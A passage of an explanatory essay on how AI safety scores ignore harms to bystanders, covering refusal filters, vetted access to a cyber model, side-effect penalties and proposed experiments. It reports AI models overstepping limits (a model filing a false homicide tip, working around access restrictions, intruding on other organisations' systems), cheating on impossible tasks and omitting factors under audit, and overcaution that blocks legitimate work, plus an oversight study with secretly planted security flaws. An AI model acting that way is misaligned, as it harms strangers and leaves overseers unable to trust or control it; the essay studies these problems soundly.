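| Open to everyone | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | −$3.0 million |
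| Blocked for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open to vetted users | $1.2 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |

Vetting is the best of these policies, but it still allows $800,000 of harm that the other 400 defenders would have prevented. Some of those defenders may be too small to apply, or may need an answer before anyone can process their application. They could easily include volunteers who maintain free software, even though many companies depend on their code.

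Anthropic can also reach some of these defenders through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone fixes them. Business customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through the service, which gives them the model's help with a defensive task without unrestricted access to it. This also protects the people who use those customers' software, most of whom have never heard of the model.

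Fable's filters have also become less strict. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, cybersecurity's share fell from roughly three-quarters to about two-thirds.

Pogorelec writes that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the new filters provide the same protection without more than half of the earlier blocks. But Anthropic may have needed better classifiers to remove those blocks safely. As with the robot in the cafeteria, better prediction can reduce needless stops without anyone accepting more risk.

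No one has yet shown that either change helps bystanders. The best test would be whether organisations with Mythos fix flaws sooner than similar organisations still waiting for access. A simple comparison of the two groups wouldn't be enough, because the organisations that pass vetting first may already have the best security teams.

### A false tip about a murder

Agents also burden strangers by acting when they should have stopped. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

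The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so it probably wasted little of their time. A more convincing tip could have sent a detective after a false lead or given a grieving family false hope. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives the 7 October date.

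Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

It regards an earlier group of incidents as much more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to the systems of other organisations, which had not agreed to any part of this. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models,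 so the incidents are poor evidence of how often ordinary users' agents do this.

Overcaution can't explain any of these cases. Anthropic's October report describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. One plausible cause is training that rewards finished tasks without counting the effects on other people. Such training would also score the agent too narrowly, but it would make the agent reckless rather than overcautious. Anthropic hasn't shown that this is the cause, although it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

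A model that refuses too much in conversation can still refuse too little when it acts. In the study of refusal benchmarks described above, Haiku 4.5 refused 9 of 100 harmless prompts in one collection, more than twice as many as Opus 5. It still sent the tip. A developer who responded by making Haiku refuse more questions would inconvenience users and might not reduce the number of tips sent to police.

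Requiring approval before a form goes to a real organisation would address the problem more directly. The delay to an automated test would have mattered little. The same rule would be more burdensome for an agent that files hundreds of routine forms a day, and a person approving that many may well miss the false one.

There is better evidence that these actions harm strangers than that refusals do, but this is partly because actions are easier to trace. The false tip was still in the police site's records months later. A repair that nobody made, or a drug that arrived late, leaves no such record. A count of known incidents will therefore tend to make acting look worse than refusing, even if both do equal harm. The police didn't know about the tip for 81 days, which suggests that such a count will miss some harmful actions too.

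### What the companies say about being unhelpful

In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and is used in training. The rules for Anthropic's classifiers, also called a constitution, are separate. Claude's constitution treats the risks of overcaution as equal to those of causing harm, and says that failing to help usually has downsides, even when it is the right choice. It criticises refusing requests because of unlikely harms and assuming bad intent on little evidence.

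It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, nearly all want to stay safe, and the few who don't could easily find the answer elsewhere, so answering is the better policy. If one person in a million could use an answer to kill thousands, refusing may be better even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

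This method can take bystanders into account, since the best response overall depends on what the users go on to do. But the model has to predict those effects, and a grader who reads only the conversation will more easily notice an annoyed user than a patient who isn't part of it. Multiplying helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI does, has the same weakness if the grader judges helpfulness by what the user wanted.

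Good principles can also have little effect when a filter makes the decision. Anthropic published the constitution months before it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The company described the block as a trade-off and said it had known that false positives would frustrate legitimate users. Its reasoning could be right, but a biologist using Fable 5 in June could have predicted its behavior better from the filter's rules than from the model's principles.

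### How far the comparison with drivers goes

AI developers and car insurers both see some harms much more easily than others. An insurer sees when a driver brakes hard, but not the queue behind a slow car. Similarly, a developer sees a dangerous answer, but not the bug that went unfixed because the AI refused to help. Collecting more data about the driver or the AI won't help if nobody collects data about the other people affected.

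A score changes a driver's behaviour differently from an AI model's. A driver has habits and motives of her own, and may ignore her insurer's score if she is late for work or worried about a cyclist. Training changes the model itself. If graders consistently reward refusals to a certain kind of question, the model may go on refusing after the grading stops. A developer can also train it to care about other people, but that too depends on what the grading rewards.

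A filter resembles an insured driver even less, because its developer chose how strict it would be. It doesn't become cautious to earn a better score. Waymo's confirmation checks are a closer comparison, since they were also a precaution that a company chose.

Running many copies of one model spreads its mistakes more widely but also makes them easier to fix. A patient whose doctor is too cautious can see another, who may judge the case differently. But if thousands of doctors rely on the same model, it may fail all of them on the same question. A thousand agents running on one model can also repeat the same harmful action before anyone notices. However, the developer can correct every copy with one update, as with Waymo's fleet.

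## Safety metrics that count costs to others

A developer can correct every copy of a model with one update, but must first know which version is better. The table compares two hypothetical agents that have each attempted 10,000 tasks. A needless stop is a stop or refusal on a safe task. Each harm has a weight of 100, and each needless stop has a weight of 2.

| Agent | Harms | Needless stops | Total cost |
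| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 200 | 100 + 400 = 500 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 300 + 40 = 340 |

A score that counts only harms puts A first. Once needless stops have a price, B comes out ahead.

### Putting a price on needless stops

The ranking depends on the price. If a needless stop costs *p*, A costs 100 + 200*p* and B costs 300 + 20*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is about 1.1. In general, the break-even price is

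*p*\* = *H* × (extra harms by B) / (extra stops by A)

where *H* is the cost of a harm. Developers should publish this figure next to the raw counts, because readers will disagree about what a stop costs but can usually tell whether it is above or below 1.1. Another way to put it is that A avoids two harms at the cost of 180 extra stops, or 90 stops per harm.

The break-even price in dollars differs a lot between uses. If A and B are driverless cars and each harm is a $100,000 crash, it is about $1,100 a stop. At $20 an hour, a stop would have to waste 56 hours of other people's time to reach that price. Blocking a busy lane for ten minutes wastes about eight hours, so A is the better car on delay alone. B would be better if needless stops sometimes did much worse damage. If a death is valued at $10 million, one death for every 9,000 stops would be enough to favor B. If A and B are office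 assistants and a typical harm is a $100 billing error, the break-even price is $1.11, or about three minutes of somebody's time, and B is probably better.

The harm counts may also be too small to trust. If both agents were equally dangerous, four harms would split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time. Testers would need roughly 80,000 tasks per agent to have a good chance of telling a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 3 in 10,000. The difference in stops, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

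A developer can also include bystanders' losses in the score used to train the agent. In the earlier threshold example, bystanders lost 4 whenever the agent declined. Subtracting 4 from the agent's score for each refusal would raise the highest risk it accepts from 1% to the right limit of 5%. Subtracting 4 only for refusals that turn out to be needless gives a limit of 5/104, or 4.8%, which is nearly as good.

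Needless refusals are hard to identify because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Reviewers can estimate how many there were from a random sample. If they check 100 of 2,000 refusals and judge 60 of them needless, the true number is probably between 1,000 and 1,400. A flat price per stop also gives a company no reason to end a stop quickly, so the price should rise with the delay.

Testers can infer from an agent's behaviour how much it will give up to avoid harming others. *HarvestBench* (2026) describes a test that shows a model an animal in its path and the cost of avoiding it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which implies that the models placed a lower value on wild ones. A similar test could vary how long a bystander has to wait and how much the agent loses by getting out of the way.

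### Two error rates, with a ceiling on each

Developers who don't want to say how many delays are worth one injury can report harms and needless stops separately and set a maximum for each. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, similarly scores harm from what a model says on a scale from 0 to 3 and, separately, harm from what it leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. On the second scale, a complete refusal to engage gets 4, and an answer that sends the user to services they have already said they can't reach gets 3.

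Ceilings avoid the argument about prices but can give odd results. With limits of 2 harms and 100 needless stops per 10,000 tasks, A fails on stops and B fails on harms. A third agent with exactly 2 harms and 100 stops would pass, even though its total cost at the earlier prices is 400, more than B's. Ceilings also give developers no reason to improve an agent that already meets both limits.

Software can hold an error rate to a ceiling automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use weaker AI models to check a stronger one. The stronger model offers several possible actions, including a conservative default *a*₀, and each checker gives every action a score *q*. The penalty for an action *a* is the total difference between its scores and the default's:

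Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The system then chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is the stronger model's own preference and *λ* sets how cautious the system is. After each task it updates *λ*:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

Here *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, *α* is the ceiling on the harm rate, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 5% and *η* is 0.3, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285, and 19 harmless ones bring it back down.

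Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software problems. For each one, an AI agent wrote a thorough fix, a medium fix and a minimal fix, and the minimal fix was the default. About half the time, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to plant a security flaw in the thorough fix.

| Setting | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
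| Ceiling of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Ceiling of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept flaws close to the ceiling, but it solved only half as many problems as the unrestricted agent. The real loss is smaller, because some of the unrestricted agent's working fixes contained a planted flaw. Still, the update rule doesn't account for problems left unsolved. Overman and Bayati assume that the default does no harm, so *λ* falls slightly after each fallback, even when someone was waiting for the repair.

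Adding a second limit, on unsolved problems, could leave no value of *λ* that satisfies both limits, because raising *λ* reduces one error and increases the other. More accurate checkers could lower both error rates.

### Counting everyone, and asking them

Both methods depend on somebody noticing the harm a stop causes. Measuring total outcomes in the affected population doesn't require tracing each harm to an agent. Examples are the national count of vehicles in fatal accidents and the death rate among all patients with an illness, including those whom surgeons turned away.

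The main weakness is that a small group's effect is hard to detect in a large total. If a city has 10,000 injury crashes a year and driverless cars' needless stops cause another 50, detecting the extra crashes would take around 16 years of data, because the total varies by about 200 in either direction by chance. If the cars keep to streets that account for 1,000 of the crashes, researchers who looked only at those streets could detect the extra crashes in under two years. They would also need to compare those streets with similar ones without the cars, in case crashes were rising everywhere.

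A count of harm across a population can show that people are worse off without showing who should pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that places a harmful order. The seller's web page, the model that followed it, and the company that let the agent spend money all contributed. A court can divide liability among them only if it has a record of the agent's decisions, so regulators need such records as well as counts of harm.

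People affected by an agent can report what no sensor recorded. For example, most of what is known about San Francisco's blocked ambulances and buses comes from city staff. But people who choose to complain are a poor sample, and punishing an agent for every complaint can cause overcaution, as it apparently did among police officers in Los Angeles. Random surveys of people on a street, or of patients whose doctors use an AI system, would be more representative, though they would still miss effects on people who don't know that a refusal affected them.

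Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many cases are missing from both. If a company logs 100 blocked streets, residents report 60, and 20 appear on both lists, then the company logged a third of the cases residents reported. If it also logged a third of all cases, there were about 300 in total. This estimate is too low if dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which they probably are.

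### Penalties for changing the world

AI researchers have approached the problem by looking for a general penalty on side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If its only reward is for crossing a room quickly, it may break a vase on the way, and designers can't list every object it should leave alone.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

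*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* × *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the reward for the task, given the current state *s*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ. The baseline *s*′ is the state with which the designer compares the result of the action. The function *d* measures how far the result is from the baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

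*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. For example, a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one it can reach two, for a penalty of 0.5, and after breaking both it can reach one, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the agent then has no reason to spare the second.

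Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

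*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where *R* is the reward for its actual task and scale(*s*) is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) over all the goals. The goals needn't resemble anything the designer cares about. Breaking expensive equipment gets in the way of so many goals that randomly chosen ones can detect it, and in one small simulated world five were enough.

The same experiments produced a simple case of overcaution. Reaching the target ended the episode, which made every other goal unattainable, so the penalty equalled the scale. The net reward for success was therefore 1 − *λ*, and with *λ* above 1, the agent never finished its task.

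### A car stalled in front of a fire station

A driverless car has stopped across the doors of a fire station. If it does nothing, the action *a* is ∅, so each term in the attainable utility penalty is *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which is zero. The penalty therefore leaves out the harm of blocking the station. Driving away would clear the doors, but the formula penalizes it as a side effect if it changes any of the *Q* values.

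Both penalties measure only the agent's options, which is part of the problem. The car can drive off at any time, so it has lost no options, while the fire crew has lost nearly all of theirs. The designer could fix this by measuring the crew's options instead, but would still need a suitable baseline. The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the result when the penalty covers the crew's options.

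| Baseline | State used for comparison | Does staying put count against the car? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The street before the trip began | Yes |
| Inaction | The street if the car had never set out | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | The street if the car did nothing right now | No |
| Competent driver | The street if a careful driver were in control | Yes |
| Always ask a person | The street if a remote worker made each decision | Only if the worker would have moved it |

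A starting-state baseline, which compares the world with how it was at the start, gives an agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

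An inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This solves the sushi problem but can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. Under some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because a broken vase matched the baseline.

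Researchers introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for a change only once. In the tests it avoided both problems, but it is also the baseline that gives the stalled car no penalty.

Looking further ahead doesn't help. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing after the current step. Once the car is blocking the doors, it stays there in both futures, so waiting adds no penalty. But a car driving past also gets a penalty when it reaches the doors, because the calculation assumes it will stop there. A car that passes in two seconds therefore gets at least as large a penalty as one that stays all night.

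Krakovna and colleagues recognise that doing nothing can be a bad baseline for a car. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so the penalty wouldn't cover coffee spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest comparing the car with one that keeps following the road, but note that this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This would work well for the car if someone answered promptly. During San Francisco's power cut, however, the baseline car would have waited in the same long queue for advice as the real one, so the comparison would have missed any harm caused by the wait.

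The assumption that inaction is harmless also appears in proposals for insuring AI agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change outside the agent, compared with doing nothing, that the agent can't easily reverse. An insurer using this definition would charge for an email the agent sent but never for one it failed to send.

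Testers can check whether an agent favours inaction by changing what happens by default. *OMIT the Action* (2026) does this with an injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if the model asks them to, and in the other, the friend will do so unless the model stops them. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, so it is not consistently choosing either outcome. A similar test for the car would have it already blocking the doors in one version and about to drive clear in the other.

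### Rewards that include other people

A designer can avoid the baseline problem by counting what other people gain and lose. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' expected rewards to the learner's own. When everyone acts at the same time, the learner's total reward is

*α*₁*r*₁ + *α*₂E[*r*₂] + *α*₃E[*r*₃] + …

where *r*₁ is its own reward and each *α* is a "caring coefficient". The learner may not know what the others want, so E averages over the possibilities. With this score, each minute that the fire crew waits counts against the car, whether or not the car did anything during that minute.

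They tested the idea in a small simulated workshop. Two agents each had to make a box, which required the only key to the factory. Each agent lost a point for every step, and the learning agent could leave with the key. The table gives the results with *α*₁ set to 1.

| Weight on the other agent (*α*₂) | What the learner does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
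| Below 1/90 | Keeps the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learner loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other agent's losses makes returning it worthwhile. Raising the weight above 1 only changes who waits, with no overall benefit. The designer doesn't need a precise weight when an agent can spare others a large loss by taking a small loss itself.

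The method has its own weaknesses. People value things on different scales, and the learner needs a reasonable estimate of what they want. Giving one bystander a high weight can also hurt another. In one example, the learner gives a gardener ten times as much weight as itself, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden. A third agent that would have taken the path through the garden then has to take a longer route.

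Another version of the reward accounts for people who act after the learner has finished by adding their expected future reward at the end of the task. If that amount is negative, the learner may get more reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if each step gives the learner a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and finishing is always possible.

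Another approach is to measure how much control bystanders have, which doesn't require knowing what they want. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure this control as empowerment, the information that someone's actions carry about where they end up. A person who picks one of four directions at random has 2 bits of empowerment if each direction leads somewhere different, and zero if obstacles leave them in the same place whichever they pick.

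Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user on a small grid shared with a bystander. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal. Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user.

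That last loss appears only because the baseline was an assistant that moved at random and would sometimes have shifted the box. The bystander would have lost nothing if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing. But a random assistant is also an odd baseline, because nobody would deploy one.

In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to give equal weight to the user's and the bystander's control. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, so a company whose customers pay for speed would have little reason to make this change voluntarily.

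### Gaming and guesswork

Each new term in a score adds another way to game it. A car could creep forward at walking pace so that it never counts as stopped. An assistant could give vague answers that don't count as refusals, although a scale like the one in *IatroBench* would catch many of them. A company could also classify its needless stops as necessary.

How auditors choose what to check can make this better or worse. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), five language models reported which factors had influenced their answers. They left out more factors when the amount of checking was proportional to what they reported than when it didn't depend on their reports. An auditor who examines only the stops that a company labels as needless gives the company a similar reason to relabel them. Randomly sampling from all stops removes that reason, if the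 auditor has the complete log.

Leaving out bystanders' losses because they are uncertain treats them as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A rough range is often enough to compare two agents. If the loss from a needless stop is between 2 and 10, B beats A across the whole range, so nobody has to agree on an exact figure. If the range includes the break-even value, nobody yet knows which agent is better. The developer can then work on narrowing the range instead of relying on the count of harms by default.

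The more serious worry is that putting a price on delay could excuse real danger. If an hour of delay is valued at $20 and a life at $10 million, 500,000 hours of delay count as much as one death. A company could use that calculation to defend software that kills one person a year but saves a large city's drivers a few seconds per trip. Many people would reject this trade, some of them rightly, because the person who dies may get none of the benefit.

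*SIGMA* (2026) specifies that an AI agent should prefer cautious actions and accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance". This makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and waiting does little harm. It doesn't clearly favour the stalled car, because blocking a fire engine also increases the chance of a disaster.

### Hard limits for the worst harms

A reasonable compromise is to cap the risk of severe harm and price everything else. The agent's developer then solves this problem:

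minimise the expected cost of delays and minor harms, subject to *P*(severe harm) ≤ *ε*

A version of the software fails if its risk of severe harm exceeds *ε*, however many minutes it saves. Among the versions that pass, the prices keep the developer from choosing one that freezes at every junction.

The limit has to count severe harm from failing to act. If it counts only people the car hits, the developer can meet it by making the car stop more often, including in front of ambulances. The limit also has to be above zero, because a car that may never take any risk of killing someone can't drive at all.

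Turner and colleagues point out that designers may not be able to list all the relevant limits in advance, and a badly chosen limit can rule out the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that is forbidden to do anything irreversible and so can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Limits therefore work best for a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are severe, such as deaths and the permanent loss of someone's records.

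Tests can confirm a strict limit only with a great deal of data. To show with 95% confidence that severe harms happen less than once in a million tasks, an agent has to complete about three million without one. The 10,000 tasks in the opening example would provide almost no evidence of this. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run average and doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes, which need separate monitoring of individual actions. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by limiting a more frequent event that leads to the severe harm, as California does by requiring companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

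Developers can also publish how many needless stops a strict limit adds for each severe harm it prevents. For example, lowering the permitted risk from two severe harms per million tasks to one might add 5,000 needless stops over those million tasks. Few people would object to that if the harm is a death and each stop lasts a minute, but they might if one stop in 5,000 blocks an ambulance.

### An experiment that would isolate monitoring

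These measures would show who is worse off because of an agent's caution, but not whether monitoring caused that caution. To test that, researchers need to run the same agent with and without a score and record what happens to bystanders in each case.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a programming agent the same 60 impossible tasks with and without a notice that an AI reviewer would check its work. The notice cut cheating from 22 tasks to 8 without reducing honest successes on solvable tasks. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), however, telling models that someone was observing their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they admitted using a hint. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment on teams of agents, some of which are told that a human auditor reviews their chat.

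Other studies bear more directly on caution. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), one model hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes when its instructions favoured caution, and did the reverse when they favoured competence. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refused about 4 percentage points more often after their reasoning mentioned a possible safety test, but not significantly more often after it mentioned a test of ability. None of these studies appears to have measured any harm the extra caution caused to others.

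In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that a model's sense of being tested and its tendency to refuse share some internal mechanisms, so changing one can directly change the other. If a model refuses less after researchers alter its sense of being tested, the intervention may have changed refusal directly.

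A better experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would get no safety score. The second would lose points for harm it caused by acting, and the third would also lose points for harm to bystanders when it stopped acting. Everything else would stay the same, including the tools, the filters and the amount of training. Each copy would then do every test task twice, once with a notice that its actions count towards a score and once without, to separate the lasting effect of training from the immediate effect of the notice. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect" for a change in a model's behaviour when its situation is presented as observed, by analogy with people who behave differently when they think someone is watching.

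The test tasks should come in pairs, with a safe and a dangerous version of each. For example, an agent that runs a clinic's booking system is asked to restart a server. In the safe version, patients can't book until the server restarts. In the dangerous version, restarting would erase the day's records. The agent can tell which version it is in by reading a log. If it restarts the server in both, it is reckless, and if it stops in both, it hasn't used the information in the log.

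Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, built matched tasks of this kind to test how agents cope with misleading messages and failing tools. They also checked that an agent that did nothing would fail every task. The clinic test needs a similar check that an idle agent leaves the patients in the safe version worse off. A separate program would log patients' missed bookings and lost records. Neither the agent nor anyone who grades the first two copies should see this log.

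The researchers would also have to decide how common danger is outside the test. Suppose the narrow score raises needless stops from 10% to 30% in the safe version, where each stop does 4 units of harm, and cuts destructive restarts from 20% to 5% in the dangerous version, where each restart does 100. If half of real tasks are dangerous, the score prevents 7.5 units of harm per task and adds only 0.4. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, it prevents 0.15 and adds about 0.8. The two effects balance when about 5% of real tasks are dangerous, so the same test results could support arguments for or against the narrow score.

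If the second copy stops more often than the first in the safe version, and patients lose more overall, then the narrow score has made the agent overcautious in a way that harms patients. If the first copy stops just as often, something else is the cause, and perhaps the agent doesn't understand the log. The third copy would show whether a fuller score solves the problem or only leads the agent to restart servers it should leave alone.

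A simulation includes only the harms to patients that the researchers thought to program, so the experiment also needs a version on real roads. An insurer could put recorders in every volunteer's car but score only a random half of the drivers. Rear-facing cameras would measure how closely other cars followed and how long they had to wait. Both groups would be recorded, as in the randomised trial of phone feedback, so the comparison would show only whether attaching money to the record affects the drivers behind.
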